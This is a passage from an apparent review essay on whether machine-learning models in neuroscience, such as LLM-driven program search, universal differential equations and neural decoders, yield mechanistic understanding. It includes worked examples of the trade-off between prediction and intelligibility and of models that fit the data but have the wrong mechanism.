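| Rats in a two-stage task | 1.4 | +0.17 | A value for each option instead of one overall preference |

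Programs selected only for their fit were too long and repetitive to understand. DataDIVER therefore then has the language model shorten programs while keeping at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of their improvement over the handcrafted model. The researchers measured complexity by counting the variables and operations in the code. Programs held to the 50 percent threshold were simpler on average than the handcrafted models, and nearly all still fitted better. Kasenberg and colleagues could readily understand the programs held to 50 percent, but often could not fully understand those held to 90 percent.

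The programs discovered from human data led to an unexpected finding. Suppose someone presses key A twice and gets 80 points, then 50. In a standard learning model, the 80 still contributes to A's value and makes another press of A more likely. In the discovered programs, the 50 replaces the 80 as A's value. The values of the other keys drift towards the recent average reward, which the 80 has raised, so the 80 makes switching more attractive. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. A reward on the last trial made people more likely to repeat their choice, while rewards from two to ten trials back made them less likely to.

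In two of the programs, a habit of repeating one key can vanish after a single press of another. Standard models imply that the longer the run of repeats, the more likely a person is to return to that key. In the data, the chance of returning rose for runs of up to five presses, then fell. These checks used the experiment that the programs came from, so they show that the patterns exist in those choices, but a new experiment would be a harder test.

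In the monkey task, earlier models added a bonus to a new image's expected reward. Curiosity therefore had to fade at the same speed as any other reward expectation, and the models underestimated how strongly monkeys favored new images at first. Eight of the nine simplified programs fixed this by storing novelty separately. If the monkey's brain does the same, some neurons should track novelty separately from expected reward, which would challenge the idea that dopamine neurons treat both as one quantity.

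### Known equations with a learned part

Sometimes a scientist already trusts part of a model. El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Universal differential equations as a unifying modeling language for neuroscience*, describe how to keep that part and let a neural network learn the rest. In its simplest form, the equation is:

dx/dt = g(x) + N(x)

Here g is the known part, which may have unknown parameters, and N is a neural network. A numerical solver starts from the system's initial state and calculates its path over time. Training compares this path with the recording, then works backwards through the solver's steps to adjust the parameters of g and the weights of N together.

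One of El-Gazzar and van Gerven's examples is the Kuramoto model, which describes how rhythms in different neurons or brain regions fall into step. Each rhythm has a phase, its position in the cycle, and the model pulls each phase towards the others. The original model treats all the rhythms as alike, but real neurons differ, so El-Gazzar and van Gerven add a neural network that learns a correction from the data. An earlier version of their article, *Universal Differential Equations as a Common Modeling Language for Neuroscience*, also covers the case in which scientists know which parts are connected but not what the connections do. The model then keeps the wiring fixed and uses neural networks to learn the function of each connection.

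The learned part of a model can fit dynamics that the known part should describe. Suppose a neuron's voltage really decays as dx/dt = −3x, and a researcher estimates the decay rate a by fitting dx/dt = −ax + N(x), where N is the learned part. The model predicts every recording correctly with a = 3 and N(x) = 0, but also with a = 1 and N(x) = −2x, so accurate predictions don't show that the estimate of a is right. Researchers can discourage N from fitting the decay by penalising large values of N, but the estimate of a then depends on the penalty.

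N is still a black box, but it is small and has a known place in the equation. A researcher can plot it or run equation discovery on it. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* describes the hoped-for output as a missing term or a regulatory structure that biologists can interpret.

### Using a black box to find where a theory fails

A black box can help a theorist even if nobody interprets it. If a handcrafted model gives people's choices a typical probability of 0.50 and a large network gives them 0.56, the network captures regularities that the handcrafted model misses. If both score 0.50, the theorist has less reason to keep looking for a better model. Kasenberg and colleagues make this argument about reward learning, where networks had clearly outperformed the handcrafted models. Better models therefore probably existed, but the networks' scores did not show how to find them.

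However, a network's score is only a lower limit on how well the data can be predicted. In the monkey dataset, the recurrent network did worse than the handcrafted model, probably because it had too little data. Someone who relied on the network would have concluded that the handcrafted model was already complete, but DataDIVER found programs that predicted the data better than that model did.

To find out where a theory fails, a researcher can replace one part of it at a time with a neural network. If predictions improve a lot when a network updates the values, but hardly at all when it makes the final choice, the theory's account of updating is the part to revise. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used this kind of search to find a predictive and interpretable model of human learning. The parts to compare came from theory, and the networks could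 represent each part in its most general form.

Researchers can also combine the two steps in one procedure. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, a framework that uses recurrent networks to capture the hidden variables behind people's choices and produces short equations for them. Unlike SINDy, SPICE doesn't need these variables to be measured, but its equations can reproduce any mistakes in the network.

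### What a search for readable models can miss

A search can only return models that its language can express. SINDy can only combine terms from its library. A network with one to four units is limited by the equation that updates each unit, as Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge. Python can express almost anything, but a language model won't try every possible program. DataDIVER's prompts sometimes asked for an idea that is common in the literature, and many of the programs used standard terms such as "learning rate". The search may therefore favour theories that psychologists already hold, although it did find rules that they had missed.

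Names can also mislead. The human programs at first appeared to update the chosen key's value gradually. When the researchers deleted operations one by one, they found that simply replacing the value predicted the choices equally well.

Several readable models can also fit the same data equally well. Suppose an animal's choices depend only on the difference between the values of two options. In one model, a reward raises the chosen option's value by 2. In another, it raises that value by 1 and lowers the other option's by 1. The difference grows by 2 in both, so the models always predict the same choices, but they predict different activity in a neuron that tracks the unchosen option's value. Ji-An and colleagues found that rewards in a four-option task sometimes lowered the values of unchosen options, while Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for a similar task raised them. These results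 may differ partly because different value updates can produce the same choices.

Posner and colleagues report that equation discovery breaks such ties by preferring the simplest candidate. That candidate may be wrong, though, because evolution did not necessarily produce the simplest possible brain.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested program search on a simulated larval zebrafish whose mechanism they knew. The simulated fish turns and swims to follow moving stripes. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's visual and movement circuits under three patterns of motion, and the team kept a fourth pattern for testing.

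The best unrestricted program predicted new recordings of the familiar patterns better than standard forecasting methods did, but it failed on the fourth pattern, which was new, and its connections between units were wrong. The team then repeated the search, specifying which units were connected but not the strengths or signs (excitatory or inhibitory) of the connections. The resulting program recovered the signs, came close to the correct strengths, and also worked on the fourth pattern. Writing the model as code did not ensure that it was correct, and the search needed anatomical knowledge that the activity recordings had not supplied.

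The team also tested the simulation's true equations without the visual input. The equations predicted activity less accurately than a simple average of past activity did, because the circuit falls quiet without input. A researcher who lacked that input and ranked models by how well they predicted activity would have rejected the correct model.

### Mechanisms as the object of learning

Posner and colleagues think machine learning should aim to find mechanisms from the start. They argue that examining a network after training is "about interpreting the model, not the world", since the network may never have learned the world's mechanism. In models of gene activity, for example, researchers found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. Examining trained protein models has worked better, revealing features that match known binding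 sites.

Their proposal is a "mechanistic world model", a system that predicts what will happen by combining reusable mechanisms. They start from Machamer, Darden and Craver's entities and activities, and define a mechanism as a function together with the types of variable it takes in and puts out. "Inhibition", for example, might take in the activity of two neurons and output the change in one of them. To describe a particular circuit, the system then specifies which neurons fill each role, a step Posner and colleagues call binding. Training would minimise a total cost:

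cost = complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for poor reuse + prediction errors across all systems

Suppose a mechanism's equation takes 20 symbols to write and binding it to a neuron takes 3. A model with a separate equation for each of ten neurons needs 200 symbols, while a model with one shared equation and ten bindings needs 50. If both predict equally well, a score that penalises length favours the shared equation. A scientist also has less to read and can start by guessing that the same equation applies to an eleventh neuron.

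Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing methods, each with some of the necessary parts. Learning the variables, mechanisms and bindings together is still unsolved, and there is no theory of when the data would be enough to identify the right ones. Good tests are also lacking, because checking a recovered mechanism requires a system whose mechanism is already known. Posner and colleagues accept that larger predictive models might develop some of these abilities without special design.

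Their claim that today's AI systems are "predictors, not explainers" is too broad. DataDIVER's language model wrote short programs that led researchers to patterns in human choices that standard models had not captured. Producing short theories, which Zador considered a human job for now, is at least partly automated in this area. Kasenberg and colleagues still chose the datasets, combined the programs into one model for each task and designed the checks. Two papers from November 2026 continued this work, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*.

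Posner and colleagues emphasize reuse, which is a weakness of DataDIVER. Kasenberg and colleagues found quite different programs for different datasets and suggested that similar tasks may involve different mental processes. But DataDIVER searched each dataset separately and did not favor mechanisms that worked in several, so it could have missed a shared one.

Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses that may not match what the brain does. They suggest testing a program by looking for neurons that track its new variables. They also suggest disturbing part of an animal's brain, altering the corresponding part of the program, and checking whether the animal's choices and the program's change in the same way.

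## Whether better prediction costs understanding

DataDIVER's most accurate programs were often too complicated to understand fully, so researchers who wanted readable programs had to give up some accuracy. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists face this choice more widely. In her view, models of how neurons encode information have become more accurate by becoming harder to understand, and better tools for analysing networks will not change that.

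### A test for intelligibility

Chirimuuta takes her test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who argued that an oracle whose predictions were always correct would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists could not grasp how it arrived at them. By his criterion, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell, without calculating the amount, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder.

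*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that which theories count as intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, treats scientists' skills as the most important part of that context, so the same equations may be intelligible to a physicist but not to a biologist.

Chirimuuta applies the test to encoding models, formulas that give a neuron's firing rate for a particular image or intended movement. Engineers invert these formulas to build decoders, programs that work out from recorded neural activity how someone wants to move and then steer a cursor or robotic arm. In her view, an encoding model only has to approximate the function that the neurons compute, and its parts need not match cells or synapses.

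### Three generations of decoder

The oldest decoder she discusses is the population vector, which Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner introduced in 1986. It rests on the assumption that each neuron in the motor cortex fires fastest for one preferred direction of movement, and that its rate falls off as the cosine of the angle from that direction. For neurons with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10, the formula is:

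rate = 20 + 10 × cos(direction of movement − preferred direction)

Suppose there are four such neurons and the intended movement is at 30 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.66 | 8.66 |
| 90° | 25 | 5 |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 |
| 270° | 15 | −5 |

The decoder assigns each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the neuron's difference from baseline, and adds the arrows up. If the difference is negative, the arrow points the opposite way, so the 0° and 180° neurons together contribute 17.32 towards 0°, and the other two contribute 10 towards 90°. The summed arrow points in the intended direction, 30°, because the tangent of 30° is 10/17.32.

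Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance how the decoder will behave. If the 90° neuron fires faster, the predicted movement shifts towards 90°. If the 0° and 180° neurons both fire faster by the same amount, the changes to their arrows cancel and the prediction stays the same.

The population vector also falsely assumes that neurons typically follow the cosine rule and that all preferred directions are equally common. If we add to the example a second neuron that prefers 90°, the contribution in that direction rises to 15, and the decoder gives about 41° instead of 30°. But a scientist could have foreseen this error too, because the extra neuron pulls the answer towards its own direction. Chirimuuta reports that the bias does little harm when the decoder produces movements in real time, presumably because the user sees the error and corrects for it.

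In 2006, Wu and colleagues introduced the Kalman filter to this field. It still assumes a linear relation between firing and movement, but it combines an estimate from the neurons' firing with a prediction from the movement so far. If the predicted speed is 10 centimetres per second, the estimate from firing is 20, and the filter gives that estimate a weight of 0.3, the result is 13. Combining the two makes the cursor less jittery. A scientist can still tell in advance that a lower weight will make the cursor smoother but slower to respond.

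Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent network to turn recorded activity directly into movement, without a formula for how the neurons encode movement. Users reached targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter. The network was also more robust to day-to-day changes in the neurons, and it could be trained on months of varied recordings, which a linear decoder tends to fit poorly. But its builders could not describe, even roughly, how a neuron's firing rate relates to the speed of the intended movement.

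### The same trend in vision

Models of visual neurons changed in a similar way. The linear-nonlinear model predicts responses to dots and bars fairly well but does poorly on photographs. One reason is that it leaves out inhibition from neurons with other preferences, which David Heeger added in his 1992 normalisation model by dividing a neuron's drive by the activity around it. A simplified version is:

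r = d / (10 + s)

Here d is the drive the neuron receives from the image, and s is the total drive to the local population, including that neuron. If both are 10, the response is 0.5. If a second pattern excites only the neighbours and raises s to 30, the response falls to 0.25. The formula is nonlinear, but it is easy to see that the extra pattern will lower the response.

Normalisation models also predicted responses to natural images poorly, and convolutional networks did much better. In 2016, McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film. The network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well even when the film was white noise, like television static, which earlier models could not do.

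### Why Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to last

According to Chirimuuta, four properties make the older models intelligible. Scientists can visualise them as a circuit diagram, which also suggests what to look for in the tissue. The models rest on an explicit assumption about the neural code, such as that a cell adds up the light in one part of the image. They are linear or nearly linear, so a change in the input has a proportionate effect on the output. Finally, they have what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls functional transparency, which here means that the modeller knows the function that turns inputs into outputs.

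The networks lack all four, and Chirimuuta thinks this results from what makes them accurate. They predict well because they approximate a complicated nonlinear function that nobody has written down. While the function is only implicit in the weights, scientists can't draw it, relate it to a theory or ask why neurons would compute it and not another. With the older models of vision, theorists could answer that last question by arguing that the function was an efficient way to process visual information.

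She accepts that researchers may get better at analysing networks, but she argues that the trade-off would remain even if they could write out a trained network's equations in full. The equations would be nonlinear and have far more terms than a handcrafted model, so nobody could tell by looking at them how changing one term would alter the output. She expects accuracy and understanding to conflict where a system has many nonlinear dependencies and scientists want to predict its behaviour outside controlled experiments, not everywhere in science.

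### Understanding a model and understanding the brain

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner agree that simple models are easier to understand, but deny that simple models therefore give us a better understanding of the brain. Scientists want to understand a phenomenon, and a model is only a means to that. Crook and Kästner judge how well someone understands a phenomenon by whether that person can make rough predictions and answer a broad range of questions about it, and can control it or at least describe how to.

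They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them. Alice has a model with all five, but she does the sums in her head, makes mistakes and always leaves out the fifth. If every factor equals 10 and the correct multipliers are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the right answer is 27. Bob gets 20, and Alice gets 26 if she remembers her multipliers. Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, even though he understands his model perfectly and she understands hers only in part.

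This example doesn't answer the hardest part of Chirimuuta's argument, because Alice's model would pass de Regt's test. The model is a weighted sum of a few known factors, and Alice can tell without calculating that raising the first factor will raise the result. The example shows that a slightly complicated model can be better than a very simple one, but not that anyone can learn much from a network when they can't say what its parts do.

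Crook and Kästner address this elsewhere by separating two reasons why a network is opaque: its training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation that researchers extract afterwards may be complicated. They think analysis can overcome the first problem, and that a complicated explanation can still be worth the effort, especially in combination with other models and experiments. They concede that it is an empirical question whether scientists gain a deeper understanding this way.

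### Evidence from the retina and V4

*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) provides one test of their reply. It studies a convolutional network, much like the one in Chirimuuta's example, that predicts the responses of salamander retinal cells. When a regularly flashing light skips a flash, these cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash. The network reproduces this burst even though it was trained only on natural scenes.

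Two earlier theories had failed to explain the timing. One held that certain cells oscillate in step with the flashes, but direct recordings did not show this. The other combined a pathway that responds to brightening (ON) with one that responds to dimming (OFF), but it could shift only the start of the burst, not its peak.

Tanaka and colleagues measured how much each of the network's 10,368 first-layer units contributed to the burst. Because the flash was the same across the whole image, they could add up the contributions of units of the same type. This left eight types, of which only three contributed much: one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. One ON pathway peaks early and is active only when the flashes are rapid, while the other peaks later and is active at every rate. The burst therefore comes sooner after rapid flashes. If the retina works this way, blocking the early ON pathway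 should stop the timing of the burst from changing with the flash rate.

This is the kind of qualitative prediction that Chirimuuta says networks don't provide, and it comes with a circuit diagram. She also says that the units of the networks in her examples should not be taken to represent anything in the animal. This seems too strong for the retina, because Tanaka and colleagues report that some of their network's internal units respond like known types of retinal cell. But they built a separate reduced model for each kind of stimulus, and none of these can replace the full network on natural scenes. Chirimuuta could still say that no single model is both accurate and easy to understand. Even so, a scientist who has the full network and the reduced models understands more about the retina than one who has only the linear-nonlinear model.

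Newer work also challenges her claim about single models. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 60 million parameters to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V4, then compressed it into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. In an earlier preprint, Cowley and Smith (2023) reported that the large network was about 50 percent more accurate than the task-trained networks then in use. Matt Smith said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that nobody needs a massive network to understand what single neurons are doing.

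Shrinking a 60-million-parameter model by a factor of 5,000 leaves about 12,000 parameters. A linear-nonlinear model that takes a 110-by-110-pixel image has slightly more, and Chirimuuta counts such models as highly intelligible. Its weights form a picture of what the cell prefers. The number of terms in an equation is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to understand, and her argument has to rest on how the terms combine. One could test directly whether scientists understand a compact model by asking them to predict, without running it, which of two new images will produce the larger response.

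### The case from cancer biology

López-Rubio and Ratti make a similar argument about molecular biology in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, based on the number of variables in a model. They hold that a mechanistic model should work like a recipe, so that biologists can test it by changing the ingredients and seeing whether the phenomenon changes as expected. If a model has hundreds of interacting genes, biologists don't know which ones to block or stimulate first. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018) had already argued in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning* that the more parts a mechanistic model has, the less it explains.

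Machine learning, however, tends to predict better with more variables and more data. López-Rubio and Ratti illustrate why with a forecast of tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth. A model that predicts the global average for every place will be badly wrong at the poles and in deserts, an error called bias. A model that divides the Earth into 510,000 patches can capture local differences, but each patch contains so few weather stations that one odd reading can distort its forecast, a sensitivity called variance. More data reduce the variance, so large datasets allow very detailed models to predict well. López-Rubio and Ratti conclude that the best predictive models will usually be too big for a person to turn into a mechanistic explanation.

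They checked this against 43 papers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project that used machine learning to link mutations to types of tumour. None of the papers gave a full mechanistic explanation of a cancer. Of the project's 31 official publications, 15 outlined a possible mechanism, but only for a few of the genes they identified.

This is weak evidence that machine learning gets in the way of explanation. The project set out to catalogue mutations and also classified tumours, which does not require finding a mechanism. López-Rubio and Ratti did not compare it with similar projects that did not use machine learning. Picking out a few genes for further experiments may be the start of an explanation rather than a substitute for one. The work on V4 suggests that researchers may need a very large model to find an accurate function but may be able to express that function with a smaller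 one.

### The link between a model and its target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks the debate puts too much weight on opacity. She argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

Her first example is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board became segregated even though the rule required only 30 percent of a coin's neighbours to match. The model is easy to understand, but it showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Finding out whether they do so in real cities required surveys and other evidence that came many years later.

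Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another predicts diseases from the medical records of hundreds of thousands of patients, but it seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and it told gay men from straight men with 91 percent accuracy when given five photographs of each person. Its makers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, so its accuracy does little to test the theory.

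The comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ greatly in what we can learn from them, but opacity can still limit understanding. To discover that a network relies on grooming, someone has to find out what it responds to. Sullivan says that a model can't provide understanding if it is a complete black box, and she recommends maps that highlight the parts of an image that affect the output. She compares networks to toy models such as Schelling's, whereas Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without describing what produces it.

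Sullivan doesn't discuss models of the brain, but her idea applies to Chirimuuta's examples. The population vector is easy to understand, but its link to the motor cortex is poor because experiments have contradicted its assumptions. Chirimuuta accepts this and concludes that understanding does not require a true or even approximately true model. She argues that people need simplifications that are strictly false because they can't grasp the brain in full detail.

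### Which disagreements are about words

Whether a false model can give understanding is partly a dispute about what "understanding" means. Some neuroscientists have proposed defining it as the ability to predict and control the brain. On that definition, a network that predicts and controls neurons better provides more understanding, so the trade-off between prediction and understanding disappears even though no one has learned anything new. Chirimuuta rejects the proposal for this reason.

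In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues offer five guidelines for avoiding such arguments. They advise researchers to define "explanation", specify which aspect of the system they want to explain, specify which features of the model explain it, say how much of the explanation the model contains, and state what must be intelligible and to whom.

Much of the dispute over the trade-off comes from different answers to these questions. Chirimuuta wants to know which function a group of neurons computes and why, while López-Rubio and Ratti want to know the steps that lead from a mutation to a tumour. Chirimuuta compares single models, while Crook and Kästner consider everything scientists learn from many models together. Crook and Kästner accept Chirimuuta's claim that a network will always be less intelligible than a handcrafted model, and suggest it may be true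 by definition.

Other parts of the dispute are empirical, such as how much accuracy researchers lose by insisting on a readable model. DataDIVER's simplified programs nearly always beat the handcrafted models of choice, so those models were not as accurate as a simple model can be. The compact V4 models show that predicting at least some neurons doesn't require a huge network, though it is less clear how easily people can anticipate what these models will do. A trade-off between prediction and understanding therefore looks unlikely to be a permanent, general rule, even if it holds for many current models.

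Evidence can also show which features of a network correspond to the brain. Colaço and colleagues cite Sexton and Love, who in 2022 replaced the activity of a network's layers with recorded brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when they matched it to a late layer. This counts against the common assumption that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas.

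Colaço and colleagues add that a model may be intelligible while its mapping to the brain is not. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a way to test the mapping by limiting how many of a network's units can be used to predict each neuron. In V1, a network with random weights predicted neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when hundreds of units could be used. A match that depends on hundreds of units is much harder to interpret than one that depends on three, even if both predict the neuron equally well.

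## Whether a model that fits the data has the right mechanism

In the complex cell example, two different mechanisms gave the same response to every image, so more images and responses would not have distinguished them. The same problem arises in systems whose activity changes over time, and an example with two units is enough to prove it.

### Two systems that always agree

In both systems, time moves in steps, u is the input, y is the output and every unit starts at 0. The arrow means that a unit's new value comes from the old values on the right. In system 1, the two units are independent. Unit 1 keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step, unit 2 keeps 0.5, and the output is their sum:

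x₁ ← 0.9x₁ + u

x₂ ← 0.5x₂ + u

y = x₁ + x₂

In system 2, unit 2 inhibits unit 1, and the output is the activity of unit 1 alone:

z₁ ← 0.9z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 2u

z₂ ← 0.5z₂ + u

y = z₁

An input pulse (u = 1 for one step) takes both units of system 1 to 1, so the output is 2. The next two outputs are 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. In system 2, the same pulse takes the units to 2 and 1. The output is again 2, and the next two outputs are 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 and 1.26 − 0.2 = 1.06.

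The systems agree on every other input too. Suppose at some moment z₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and z₂ equals x₂, as they do at the start, when everything is 0. The next value of z₁ is then 0.9(x₁ + x₂) − 0.4x₂ + 2u, which simplifies to 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2u. This is the sum of system 1's new values, so the two outputs stay equal at every later step. An experimenter who only supplies inputs and measures outputs cannot tell the systems apart.

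Silencing unit 2, by holding it at 0, does tell them apart:

| Response to a pulse | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both units working | 2, 1.4, 1.06 | 2, 1.4, 1.06 |
| Unit 2 silenced | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 2, 1.8, 1.62 |

Silencing unit 2 lowers the output in system 1, because unit 2 was contributing to it. In system 2, silencing unit 2 raises the output from the second step on, because unit 2 was inhibiting unit 1. Recording unit 2 without silencing it would not have distinguished the systems, since its activity is 1, 0.5, 0.25 in both.

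The same trick works for any linear system. Let x stand for the list of all the units' activities, and let the matrices A, B and C hold the connections, input weights and output weights:

x ← Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Choose any invertible matrix T and define new units z = Tx. These follow the equations

z ← TAT⁻¹z + TBu, y = CT⁻¹z

and give the same output as before. In the example, T replaces unit 1 with the sum of the two units and leaves unit 2 alone. There are infinitely many choices of T, and most of them imply different connections.

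Real neurons are nonlinear. If every unit had a nonlinearity of known shape, unlimited noise-free data would rule out most of these alternatives. But recordings are short and noisy, so wrong models can still fit them.

### False structure in models that predict well

In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tatiana Engel describes the common assumption that if a model predicts a system well, it should work in a similar way, so studying the model will show how the system works. Genkin and Engel (2020) tested this assumption on simulated spikes whose source they knew, in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*.

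In the model, a hidden quantity moves like a ball on a bumpy landscape, jostled by noise, and its position sets the neuron's firing rate. Activity tends to settle in the valleys. A landscape with one valley describes activity that fluctuates around a single level, and one with two valleys describes activity that switches between two levels. A computer adjusts the landscape step by step to make the recorded spikes more probable. Researchers can then compare the fitted landscape with the true one, which they can't do with the weights of an ordinary neural network.

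Partway through the fitting, the landscape closely matched the true one. It then gained features that the true one lacked, because the procedure had begun to fit the noise. Researchers usually guard against this by testing each version on spikes left out of the fitting and keeping the one that predicts them best. This check was unreliable here because the false features barely affected the predictions. A long series of different landscapes predicted the left-out spikes almost equally well, and noise in those spikes largely determined which one was selected. For some simulated datasets the selected landscape was close to the truth, but for others it had false features, even though Genkin and Engel had given the procedure the correct noise level and the correct relation between position and firing rate.

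True features should appear in every sample of data, whereas noise differs from sample to sample, and their remedy relies on this difference. They fit separate landscapes to two halves of the data and compare landscapes of equal complexity. The two nearly coincide until they have all the true features, then diverge, so the researcher keeps the most complex pair that still match. Genkin and Engel applied this method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity alternates between vigorous and faint firing. The landscapes that predicted best differed depending on which part of the data they were fit to. The new method consistently found two valleys, which suggests that the cortex switches between two states. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* uses the same method to choose between models of a different brain area.

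Comparing samples gets rid of features that come from noise. It can't separate systems 1 and 2, which would fit every sample equally well.

Neuroscientists often infer a few hidden variables from some of the neurons they record, then test these variables by using them to predict the activity of the other neurons. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) simulated a known system and fitted many models to its activity. They found that the models that predicted well contained the true hidden states, but some also contained a good deal that the true system did not. In one case, the true system cycled through four states, and one model had this cycle plus extra states leading into and out of it. The extra states did not harm the predictions because they produced the same neural activity as the true ones.

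Dabholkar and Barak propose a second test, in which the model has to learn to predict the activity of new neurons from only a few trials. If those trials supply 40 observations, a model with four states has ten to learn each state's effect on a new neuron from. A model that spreads the same activity over eight states has five for each, so its estimates are noisier and it predicts worse. In their simulations, among models that did almost equally well on the standard test, those with less false structure did better on the new one.

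Researchers can also make the right model harder to identify by giving every candidate more freedom to fit the data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares twenty models on a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. The models predicted people's choices much better when the researchers reweighted or mixed the models' features. But when the researchers simulated choices from one of the models and tried to identify it from those choices, the same freedom made them more likely to pick the wrong model. Brain-Score's regressions allow this kind of mixing.

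### One rhythm from many circuits

The mechanism can remain uncertain even if scientists know all the parts and the equations that govern them. The pyloric network, a small group of neurons in crustaceans, produces a steady rhythm that moves part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with very different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms, so a scientist who recorded only the rhythm could not infer the settings.

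All these circuits have the same parts and connections, and in that sense one could say they share a mechanism. Knowing what they share is not enough to predict a drug's effect, because two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently when the drug weakens one of their currents. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, varied the settings of a population of pyloric models and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own currents.

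Simulations can show that certain settings would work without showing that animals have them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to examine critically the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely. Even if all crabs had similar settings, someone who knew only the rhythm would still not know what those settings were.

### A network that predicts orbits

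Planetary motion makes a good test because the right mechanism is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

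Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to output the force on a planet, which anyone who knew Newton's law could calculate from the masses and the distance. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used equation discovery to find a formula for its answers. The true law is:

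F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The team repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a model the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure was not at fault. Equation discovery returns some formula even when no simple law exists, so the strange formulas probably don't describe what the network computes. But the differences between them are still good evidence that the network did not apply one law everywhere.

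Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on lists of moves became good at choosing legal ones. When the team trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board matched those on the real one. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a network can predict moves without distinguishing between them.

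Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network began with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

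With 100 positions, a simple probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results were reversed, and the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's law because of this approximation, which is accurate when the time step is short:

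next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by their predictions would therefore have picked the one without Newton's law. Liu and colleagues could steer the network towards that law by restricting it to two positions because they knew the law needs only two, but neuroscientists seldom know in advance which restriction to impose.

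### Relations that survive an intervention

If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, according to Newton's law. Someone who had fitted a curve to the planet's past positions would still predict the same circle. That circle describes the path only while the sun's mass stays the same, whereas Newton's law holds before and after the change. Liu and colleagues suspect that only models with the underlying law can handle situations this unfamiliar, but they did not test their networks on any.

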